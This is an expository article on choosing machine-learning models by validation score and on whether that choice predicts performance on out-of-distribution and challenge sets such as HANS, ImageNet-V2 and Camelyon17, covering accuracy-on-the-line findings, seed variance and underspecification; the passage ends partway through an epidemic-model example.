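# Validation scores, challenge sets and the choice of models that generalise

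## How models are chosen and what challenge sets test

In machine learning, model selection is the choice of one trained model from several candidates. Training involves random choices, and settings whose best values nobody knows in advance, so a developer usually trains several models, or saves many versions of one, then chooses which to keep. The most common method is to score them all on a validation set, which is labelled data that played no part in training, and keep the model with the highest score. The validation set normally comes from the same source as the training data, so a high score is good evidence that a model will do well on more data of the same kind. Published studies disagree on whether it is also evidence that the model will do well elsewhere, such as at another hospital or on sentences with an unusual structure.

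### The selection routine

The developer first splits the labelled data into three parts. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, assign each part a separate role. The developer uses the training data to fit the model's parameters and the validation data to make choices such as the architecture, when to stop training and the threshold for a positive answer. The test set stays untouched until all those choices are final. The developer therefore trains the candidate models on the training data, scores each on the validation data, and runs only the best one on the test set to get a figure to report.

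The test set is necessary because the best of many validation scores is partly luck. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, took BERT, a widely used language model, and fine-tuned it (trained it further on a specific task) hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one text implies another, the best run reached 77.3% on the validation set, where earlier papers with the same model had reported about 70%. On all four of their datasets the expected best score was still rising at the largest number of runs they tried. Some of that gain may come from better models. Some of it must come from a lucky match with the validation examples, of which RTE has only 277, and the validation score alone cannot separate the two. Baygin and colleagues add that data used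 to decide when to stop training are still development data, whatever name they carry. (Many papers do in fact say "development set" for the validation set.)

### What the candidates are

The same routine covers quite different choices, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

The most closely related candidates are checkpoints, which are copies of one model's weights from different points of a single training run. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing among them. In post-hoc selection, the run continues to its planned end and the developer then chooses from all the checkpoints. In early stopping, the run ends once the validation score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training data (20 in the paper's experiments), and the developer keeps the best checkpoint up to that point. Early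 stopping saves computing time but can miss a better checkpoint that would have come later. The validation criteria that worked well in post-hoc selection often did not work well under early stopping.

Models from separate runs may differ only in the seed. In Dodge and colleagues' experiments, the seed determined the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, which held 0.0006% of the model's parameters. Models can also be trained with different hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that the developer fixes before a run. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*) drew 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm they tested, and they regard choosing among such settings as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Finally, models can differ in their whole architecture, and their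 validation scores are then often much further apart than those of two models that differ only in seed.

### The assumption behind the routine

A developer who picks the model with the highest validation score assumes that the models would rank in the same order on whatever the developer cares about. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, describe this as an assumption that validation performance correlates with a model's general ability.

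How safe it is to choose a model by its validation score depends on where the target data come from. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, distinguish in-distribution (ID) examples, which are new to the model but come from the same distribution as the training set, from out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, which come from a different one. For ID data, this way of choosing has a statistical basis, because a held-out score, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, amounts to a guarantee about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not extend to OOD data. Anyone who selects a model on ordinary validation data and deploys it elsewhere needs the further assumption, stated by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz,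 that the training and test distributions are similar.

The choice of validation set also depends on what will be new when the model is used. If a developer pools scans from several hospitals and splits them at random, the validation set is in-distribution and can support claims only about new scans from those hospitals. Baygin and colleagues point out that the developer has to hold out whole hospitals to support a claim about a new one.

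The assumption is only about the order of the models. If every model loses about twenty points in the new setting, the routine will still have picked the right one. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that model rankings have carried over between datasets far better than absolute scores. However, Zhou and colleagues found weak correlations between validation scores and scores on several challenge sets.

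### Natural language inference and MNLI

Much of the evidence comes from one task, natural language inference (NLI). The model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the standard dataset, MultiNLI, or MNLI. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise, one certainly true, one possibly true and one certainly false.

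Only five of MNLI's ten genres appear in the training set. The validation and test sets each have a "matched" half from those five genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five, so MNLI includes a mild OOD test. The assumption about order held up on this test, and the mismatched data was hardly any harder. The three architectures that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI scored 64.8%, 66.9% and 72.3% on the matched test data and 64.5%, 66.9% and 72.1% on the mismatched data.

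### Kinds of challenge test

A challenge set is a test set built to probe a particular ability or weakness. Researchers also call these analysis, stress or diagnostic sets. D'Amour and colleagues divide such tests into stratified evaluations, which report results by subgroup; shifted evaluations, which report results on shifted data; and contrastive evaluations, which report results on matched sets of inputs.

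Researchers can measure results by subgroup without new data by sorting the examples in an ordinary test set by some feature and scoring each group separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, did this with MNLI. Crowdworkers who have to write a false sentence often use a negation ("You outwitted me", "You have never outwitted me"), so words like "never" and "nobody" are associated with the label "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues formed six groups, one for each label with and without such words. A BERT model had an average accuracy of 82.5% but a worst-group accuracy of 65.7%. An average can hide poor results on a small group. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, made up less than 1% of the training examples, and in test data of the same make-up a model could get every such example wrong and lose less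 than one point of average accuracy.

For a shifted test, the researcher draws data from another source or systematically alters the inputs. In the Camelyon17 task from Koh and colleagues' *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, the model has to detect tumour tissue in small image patches from lymph-node slides. The slides come from five hospitals, which probably differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. Three hospitals supply the training data and the ID validation set, and the other two are used for OOD evaluation. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports that the selected checkpoint of one image classifier trained this way scored 96.6% on ID validation data, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two unseen hospitals. This drop is large, but it does not show whether the selection routine chose badly, because the other checkpoints may have done even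 worse.

Matched inputs test single decisions more closely. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test examples so that the correct answer would change. In one example, the model sees photographs and a caption that describes two chow dogs as face to face. The caption is true, but changing "two" to "three" makes it false. A model counts as consistent only if it answers correctly on every version, so one that ignores the number word fails. Other matched tests use edits that should not change the answer. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that failing a contrast set shows that a model lacks an ability, but passing cannot confirm that the model has it, because no set covers all the relevant inputs. The same limit applies to other challenge sets and to ordinary test sets.

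### HANS

Researchers most often pair MNLI with the challenge set HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. A typical item has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". The premise does not entail the hypothesis, but the two sentences use the same words, so a model that answers "entailment" whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis will get the item wrong.

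In the MNLI training set, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen counted 2,158 examples in which that shortcut gives the right label and 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model can use a second shortcut for those and keep the first. The MNLI validation set was collected in the same way, so there is little reason to expect a different balance in it.

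HANS also covers two narrower forms of the shortcut. One treats any unbroken stretch of the premise as entailed by it. The other treats any complete grammatical unit in the premise as entailed, so a model using it would wrongly predict that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" entails "The artist slept". HANS has ten sentence templates for each of the three forms, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it fails, with 1,000 examples generated from each template. It has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and counts a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" predictions as non-entailment. Because half the examples are labelled entailment, a model that always predicts entailment scores 50% overall, so papers often give results for the non-entailment half alone. On that half, the four models in the original study, including BERT, mostly scored below 10%, though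 all of them did well on MNLI.

### Correlation and selection regret

To find out whether validation scores are a good guide, a researcher needs several candidates with a score on both kinds of data. Suppose there are five:

| Model | Validation score | Challenge score | Validation rank | Challenge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1 | 62 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 84.3 | 48 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 84.4 | 66 | 3 | 1 |
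| D | 84.6 | 51 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 84.8 | 55 | 1 | 3 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Here it is about −0.31. Because it uses the scores themselves, one model with extreme scores can change it a lot.

Spearman's correlation suits the purpose better because, like the routine itself, it uses only the order of the models. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The differences here are 3, −1, 2, −2 and −2. Their squares add up to 22, so the correlation is 1 − 132/120, or −0.1. The order on the validation set is therefore almost no help in predicting the order on the challenge set. Zhou and colleagues computed the correlation over the checkpoints of each run and averaged the results over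 seeds, while D'Amour and colleagues computed it over separately trained models.

Selection regret measures how many points the choice loses, which neither coefficient shows. It is the target score of the best candidate minus the target score of the chosen one. A developer who picks the model with the highest validation score gets model E, which scores 55 on the challenge set. Model C scores 66, so the regret is 11 points. Picking one of the five at random would give an expected regret of 9.6 points. Apicella and colleagues use a related measure, the same difference divided by the best score, which here is 17%. Regret depends only on the model at the top of the validation ranking, so correlation does not always predict it. If C and E exchanged their challenge scores, Spearman's correlation would still be weak, at 0.3, but the regret would be zero.

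A wide spread of challenge scores and a weak correlation with validation scores are separate findings, so D'Amour and colleagues assess both the size of the variation and whether ID scores predict it. The five challenge scores above span 18 points. If the same scores followed the order of the validation scores, from 48 for A up to 66 for E, they would still span 18 points, but Spearman's correlation would be 1 and the developer would lose nothing by trusting validation. If the scores instead kept their original ranks but were closer together, at 55.2, 54.8, 55.3, 54.9 and 55.0, the correlation would still be −0.1, but the developer would lose only 0.3 of a point by trusting validation.

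## The case that standard validation is a good guide

Researchers have found on many datasets that when one model beats another on in-distribution data, it usually does so on out-of-distribution data too. This is the basis of the case for standard validation. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, where researchers have scored hundreds or thousands of models on the same pairs of test sets.

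### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether a decade of competition on two image benchmarks had produced models that were good only at those benchmarks. The benchmarks were CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand. The researchers collected new images from the original sources and had people label them under the original instructions. This produced 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, in sets now called CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2. For ImageNet, they compared results on the new images with results on the validation set, because most papers had both developed and tested their models on it. The experiment therefore tests choices that a whole field had made by validation score.

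Nearly all the models lost a lot of accuracy, 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but their order hardly changed. The paper's main table lists 15 models, and none of them moved more than three places in the full rankings. The lines that best fit the scores were:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7 points
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

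The CIFAR-10 model that scored best on the old images also scored best on the new ones. The ImageNet model that scored best on the old images fell to third on the new ones, but it and the new leader both scored 72.2%, so the selection regret was less than a tenth of a point.

Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old images came with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. This is evidence against the worry that prompted the study, that researchers had been fitting their models to the particular images in the old test sets. If they had, the newest models, which had been tuned the most, should have gained the least on new images. Recht and colleagues concede that they could not have detected overfitting that reduced every model's accuracy on new images by the same amount, but that would leave the ranking unchanged.

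The researchers think the new images were a little harder. At least ten crowdworkers had judged whether each candidate image belonged to its ImageNet class. When the researchers chose images that workers had accepted about as often as the original ones, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they chose only the images with the highest acceptance rates, it was 2.1 points higher. In both cases, the models' new scores plotted against their original scores stayed close to a straight line, even though the change in acceptance rates had moved the average score by 14 points.

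### The experiment with 3,000 models

A careful copy of a test set is a mild shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how much further the pattern extends. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on data from one, varying the architecture, seed, optimisation algorithm and amount of training data. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out data from the same distribution (ID) and on test data from the other (OOD), then plotted the two accuracies against each other to see how close the points came to a line. In all, they ran about 100,000 evaluations on more than 3,000 models, including modern neural networks and much older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours.

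They rescaled both axes with the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. Probits have no upper or lower limit. Accuracy stops at 0% and 100%, so a line fitted to plain percentages must at some point predict impossible accuracies. The CIFAR-10 line above, for example, predicts that a model with 40% accuracy on the old images will have −5.1% on the new ones.

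Recht and colleagues had already given a simple model that shows why the probit scale might straighten the trend. Suppose that each image has a difficulty t, that each classifier has a skill s, and that the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t). Suppose also that difficulty in a test set is normally distributed with mean m and variance V. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − m)/√(1 + V)),

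so the probit of the accuracy is (s − m)/√(1 + V), a linear function of skill. This is true of any test set of this kind. Eliminating s from the equations for two test sets therefore leaves a linear relation between the two probits, with slope √(1 + V₁)/√(1 + V₂) and intercept (m₁ − m₂)/√(1 + V₂).

If the new test set has the same spread of difficulty and every model loses 0.5 on the probit scale, three models change as follows:

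| Old accuracy | Old probit | New probit | New accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 0 | −0.5 | 30.9% | 19.1 |
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 4.4 |

The scores lie on a curve when plotted as percentages and on a straight line after the probit transform. The transform never changes the order of the models, so it doesn't affect which one a developer would pick. Recht and colleagues offered the skill model as an illustration and warned against taking it as the true explanation.

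### How closely the models follow the line

The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in one score that a line through the other accounts for. It is 1 when every point is on the line. Miller and colleagues report these values on the probit scale, among others:

| Training data | What changes in the OOD test data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuilt test set (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.995 | 1,060 |
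| CIFAR-10 | Images from another collection (CINIC-10) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial change of brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | Rebuilt test set (ImageNet-V2) | 0.996 | 219 |
| YCB-Objects (estimating the pose of objects) | Lighting and texture | 0.975 | 39 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs), pretrained models | New camera locations | 0.881 | 66 |
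| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 0.536 | 63 |

The pattern extends beyond academic copies of academic test sets, since FMoW and iWildCam come from the WILDS collection. The FMoW result supports standard validation especially strongly, because its OOD score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

Another experiment by Miller and colleagues applies more directly to the choice between candidate models in an ordinary project. They tested models trained on CIFAR-10 on another rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2, and varied one thing at a time. They changed hyperparameters such as model size and regularisation, scored networks after every epoch, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the data. Each change moved the models along the existing line, with an R² of 0.99 every time. They found the same on four other shifts, including FMoW. On these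 datasets, a hyperparameter setting or a longer run that raises ID accuracy should therefore raise OOD accuracy by the amount the line predicts.

Miller and colleagues conclude that, where the trend holds, finding the best model for the shifted data reduces to finding the best one on ID data. They also conjecture that, for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, a single rising curve predicts the OOD accuracy of every model trained in the standard way to within one percentage point. If they are right, selection regret on such a shift cannot exceed two points, apart from sampling error in the validation scores. Any rival to the chosen model has a lower ID accuracy, so the curve predicts no higher OOD accuracy for it. The chosen model can fall at most one point below its prediction, and the rival can rise at most one point above its own. A loss of two points is small when the candidates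 differ widely, as they did in these experiments, but it can be more than the whole difference between two seeds of one model.

### Why there might be a line

The older theory of distribution shift does not predict such a regular trend. It bounds the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by a distance between the two distributions. When that distance is large, the bound allows almost any OOD score.

Miller and colleagues prove that a line does arise in a simple case. There are two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, and the inputs of each class form a round Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, centred at yμ and with standard deviation σ. The shift rescales the centre by a factor α, moves it by β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. Take a linear classifier with a weight vector w of length 1. Its ID accuracy has the probit w·μ/σ. After the shift, the probit is

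(α/γ)(w·μ/σ) + (β/γσ)(w·Δ).

The left-hand term is the ID probit times a constant shared by all classifiers. The other term depends on the angle between w and Δ, and in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. The typical size of w·Δ is 1/√d, or about 0.003 in the simulation with 100,000 dimensions. All the classifiers therefore lie very close to one line with slope α/γ. Some nonlinear methods in the simulation also fell close to this line, although the proof does not cover them.

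The proof assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. This assumption can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses a direction that hurts some of them much more than others, or if the pretraining data contain information about the shift. The proof also assumes that the clouds keep their shape, which led Miller and colleagues to run a test on real images. The R² was only 0.44 when they added ordinary Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

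Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain these trends without modelling the data as Gaussian clouds. Their explanation is based on the fact that image classifiers make similar errors. For pairs of models, they measured the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs. It would be 18% for two models with independent errors and accuracies of 60% and 70%.

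In the extreme case, a better model gets right everything that a weaker one does, plus some more. Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% then differ only on two groups of images, each a tenth of the data. Each group can be more or less common in new data. If neither group's share changes by a large proportion, the gaps in accuracy between the models keep roughly their old ratio, and the three models stay near a line when accuracy on the new data is plotted against accuracy on the old.

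Mania and Sra use invented examples to show that both conditions are necessary for their guarantee. With nested errors but a strong shift, models at 60%, 70% and 80% can end up at 50%, 90% and 90%. With independent errors and a shift no larger than the one they measured between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the same models can end up at 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%. The second outcome is much worse for model selection, because the 70% model falls below the 60% one. In the first, the accuracies no longer follow a line, but the model with the highest ID score is still among the best. So a developer most needs the candidates to make similar errors on the new data as well as the old. Mania and Sra say they do not know why models are so similar, or when to expect it.

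In their analysis, the probit scale improved the linear fit only slightly. For the 66 ImageNet models, R² was 0.988 for a line in plain percentages and 0.998 for a line on the probit scale. A line of two straight pieces in plain percentages reached 0.997.

### Exceptions in the same study

Miller and colleagues found only a loose relation between ID and OOD accuracy for several image corruptions, including Gaussian noise. Their most serious exception was Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task with slides from several hospitals. Models with an ID accuracy of about 95% had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. A developer choosing among them by ID accuracy could lose up to 45 points of OOD accuracy.

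Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so variation between random seeds cannot be the whole explanation. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images, reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it. Miller and colleagues suspected that the cause might be the similarity of images from the same slide or hospital, which makes a test set effectively smaller. They imitated this on CIFAR-10 by building data from a few images and many altered copies of each. OOD scores became more variable, much more so when the test set was built this way than when the training set was. This result makes their explanation plausible but does not establish that it is correct for Camelyon17.

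*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that noisy labels together with irrelevant features can make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy negative. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a strong correlation across the OOD data as a whole can hide subsets where it does not hold.

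### What later work confirms and narrows

Most models in the 2021 experiments had seen only the ID training data, whereas developers now usually start from a model pretrained on a much larger collection. Training on other data was already the best-known way to move a model off the line relating ID and OOD accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that most robustness techniques gave no robustness to the natural shifts in the study. The main exception was training on larger and more diverse datasets, which helped in several cases.

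Miller and colleagues found that pretraining broke the trend in some cases but not others. Models pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam they formed a different line, so ID accuracy is unreliable for comparing a pretrained model with one trained from scratch on that task. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning also fell off the line.

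Fine-tuning also complicates the finding about training length. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* reports that models pretrained on larger datasets are above the line during fine-tuning, meaning that they do better on OOD data than their ID accuracy suggests, but lose this advantage by the time training converges. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run could therefore beat the final one on OOD data if the rest of the run adds little ID accuracy.

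The evidence for choosing an architecture by its benchmark score has become stronger. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately unlike it, with a thousand unrelated classes and labels taken from web captions without human checking. They trained nine well-known architectures on it from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracies ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. Because every model was retrained on the new data, the result applies to architectures and does not test whether one set of trained weights will keep its rank in a new setting.

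Among models that keep their weights, how well validation accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data depends heavily on the size of the shift. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) compares models that learned from unlabelled images. Their ImageNet validation accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but only at about 0.6 with accuracy on sketches, on artistic renditions and on photographs that earlier researchers had picked because classifiers got them wrong. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on images with gradually increasing disturbances, also finds a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. Larger models did better on its OOD images, but in the one model family for which it gives a figure, they had no advantage after allowing for ID accuracy.

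Two studies from 2026 extend the question to language models. One of them, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tunes models of different sizes to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The largest model in each family was the best on both in-distribution data and new kinds of experiment. Its advantage was about seven times as large on the new experiments, because the models were almost tied on in-distribution data. Sampling error can easily hide differences that small, even when they rank the models correctly.

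Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned eight language models from three families on 128 examples from MNLI and tested them on seven other datasets, including HANS. Because they regard ID performance as an obvious common cause of OOD performance, they removed its effect statistically before comparing the test sets. They then found no consistent pattern, as a model that did better than expected from its ID score on one dataset might do better or worse than expected on another.

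The published averages over three runs can also be used to calculate the selection regret. SmolLM 3B had the highest MNLI score, at 93.7%.

| OOD test set | SmolLM 3B | Best of the eight | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 94.8 | 94.8 | 0 |
| HANS | 63.4 | 63.4 | 0 |
| PAWS | 68.7 | 68.7 | 0 |
| RTE | 68.4 | 71.2 | 2.8 |
| ANLI | 62.9 | 68.3 | 5.4 |
| WNLI | 57.7 | 68.2 | 10.5 |
| SciTail | 52.6 | 74.7 | 22.1 |

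Choosing a model by its MNLI score gave an average regret of 5.8 points, against 11.7 for choosing at random, so the score was worth using. On SciTail, however, the model with the highest MNLI score was the worst of the eight.

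## The case that validation scores cannot tell good generalisers from bad

The studies that found a close link between ID and OOD accuracy mostly compared models whose ID scores were far apart. When a developer chooses among seeds or late checkpoints of one model, the scores are much closer, often within a point of each other. Several studies have found that models with nearly equal validation scores can perform very differently on other data. In these studies, validation scores were little help in predicting which model would do better there, so choosing the highest score among such models is close to choosing at random.

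### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested every copy on HANS. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and trained for three epochs. They differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. The researchers did not use the MNLI validation set during training, so it served as a fresh in-distribution test.

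The copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on that set, and they made many of the same mistakes. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 copies were right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on the same 526.

On HANS the copies were fairly consistent except on the items where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer. Accuracy there ranged from 5% to 55%. These items contain five types of sentence:

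| Sentence type | Premise | False hypothesis | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctors visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctors | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge near the actor saw the tourist | The tourist saw the actor | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actor called the banker who the tourist saw | The banker called the tourist | 9% | 33% | 67% |
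| Conjunction | The doctor saw the judge and the actor | The judge saw the actor | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senator was helped by the manager | The senator helped the manager | 0% | 1% | 4% |

McCoy and colleagues report these ranges but not whether the scores correlate with MNLI scores. If there is no correlation, a developer who keeps the copy with the best MNLI score can expect 19% on the swapped sentences, 47 points below the best copy. The loss is much smaller on broader tests, because the differences partly average out. When Zhou and colleagues trained models with ten seeds each, the gap between the highest and lowest scores on all of HANS was about 4 points. All of McCoy and colleagues' copies failed on the passive sentences, so choosing among them could not have helped there.

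McCoy and colleagues think that many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, and that the starting weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. They cite earlier experiments with the same pattern. In one, by Weber and others, 50 copies of a model all scored above 99% on an ID test of symbol replacement, but ranged from nearly 0% to over 90% on the most variable OOD test. Those experiments used artificial training data from which the researchers deliberately left out certain kinds of example, whereas MNLI is ordinary English that nobody designed to be ambiguous in this way.

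### How much a small lead on validation is worth

Even a lead of half a point on validation data may mean very little. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) tested whether random seeds that give high scores on one set of images also do so on another. Jordan trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. Some runs differed by more than a point on the full test set, but the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

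The test scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Jordan estimated that it would be only 0.033 points if each network could be scored on the whole distribution the test images came from. Real differences between the networks therefore accounted for about a twentieth of the variance in test scores, and the rest was noise from the limited number of images. This noise shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so reducing it to the size of the real differences would take roughly 190,000 test images.

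Validation scores are more useful when some runs go badly wrong. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. For BERT-base, the 15% of runs with the best validation scores scored only 0.09 points above average on the test set. BERT-large was much less stable, with an estimated real standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for BERT-base. Its validation scores helped identify the better runs.

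Seeds differ more on shifted data, and the differences are real. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of the image classifier ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their accuracy with the noise removed. It was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of drawings. Jordan does not know why the spread grows under shift. With a spread of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ by more than a point on drawings, on average. A bigger validation set would mostly confirm that the candidate models are equally good on ID data, even though they differ on drawings.

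### Correlations within a training run

Choosing among checkpoints raises the same problem. Zhou and colleagues studied it with two sizes each of the pretrained language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and with the older model ESIM. They trained each model with ten seeds on MNLI combined with SNLI, a similar dataset. For the pretrained models they saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, which gave 117 per run.

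They tested the models on three standard sets, namely the SNLI validation set and the two halves of the MNLI one, and on twelve challenge sets. These included HANS and the six parts of a suite called the Stress Test, each of which targets one weakness, such as spelling errors, negation or numerical reasoning. Let aᵢ(t, s) be the accuracy on dataset i of checkpoint t from the run with seed s. For T checkpoints and a set S of seeds, the correlation between datasets i and j is

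Corr(i, j) = (1/|S|) Σₛ Spearman[aᵢ(1, s), …, aᵢ(T, s); aⱼ(1, s), …, aⱼ(T, s)].

The formula never compares checkpoints from different runs, so a seed that is better on everything cannot raise the figure.

Among the three standard sets the correlations were above 0.95, even with the half of MNLI whose genres are missing from its training data. Between standard and challenge sets they were low. The lowest were for the Stress Test's numerical reasoning part and its word overlap part, which adds the meaningless phrase "and true is true" to the hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues drew two conclusions about model selection:

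- Performance on a standard validation set does not represent performance on some challenge sets well enough.
- When researchers select models on standard validation data and then compare them on challenge sets, the comparison may be unreliable.

The second conclusion affects much published work, because all the earlier challenge-set studies of NLI had selected their models this way. The training curves show how such a comparison can go wrong. Accuracy on MNLI and SNLI rose smoothly, but accuracy on HANS and on numerical reasoning fluctuated throughout training, and two neighbouring checkpoints could differ greatly in numerical reasoning accuracy. A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the highest MNLI score therefore gets whatever numerical accuracy the model happens to have at that step.

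The values above 0.95 are weak evidence that the standard sets can rank the last few checkpoints. A model improves on all three sets as it learns, so their scores would correlate over a whole run even if none of them could do this. The low values are more informative because they show that accuracy on some challenge sets does not even follow the general progress of training. Still, the average includes early checkpoints that no developer would keep, and it does not show how much accuracy developers lose by choosing a checkpoint by its validation score.

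Some challenge sets are more unstable than others. Over ten seeds of BERT-base, the standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.24 points on MNLI, 1.5 on HANS, 3.8 on numerical reasoning and 0.4 on a set that swaps single words in SNLI sentences. Zhou and colleagues attribute the large values mainly to similarity between a set's examples, because a model tends to get similar examples right or wrong together.

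### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call the general condition underspecification. Let 𝓕 be the set of functions that a model could learn, P the training distribution, and ℓ a measure of the error in a prediction. The risk of a function f is its expected error on new data from P:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models whose risk (expected loss on the distribution the validation data come from) is similar and close to the lowest possible. A validation score estimates this risk, which is nearly the same for all of these models, so a developer cannot use it to tell which one the procedure has returned. This does no harm if the models all behave alike wherever the developer uses them, but it matters when they behave differently on data from outside that distribution.

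One of the paper's examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference but not β or D separately.

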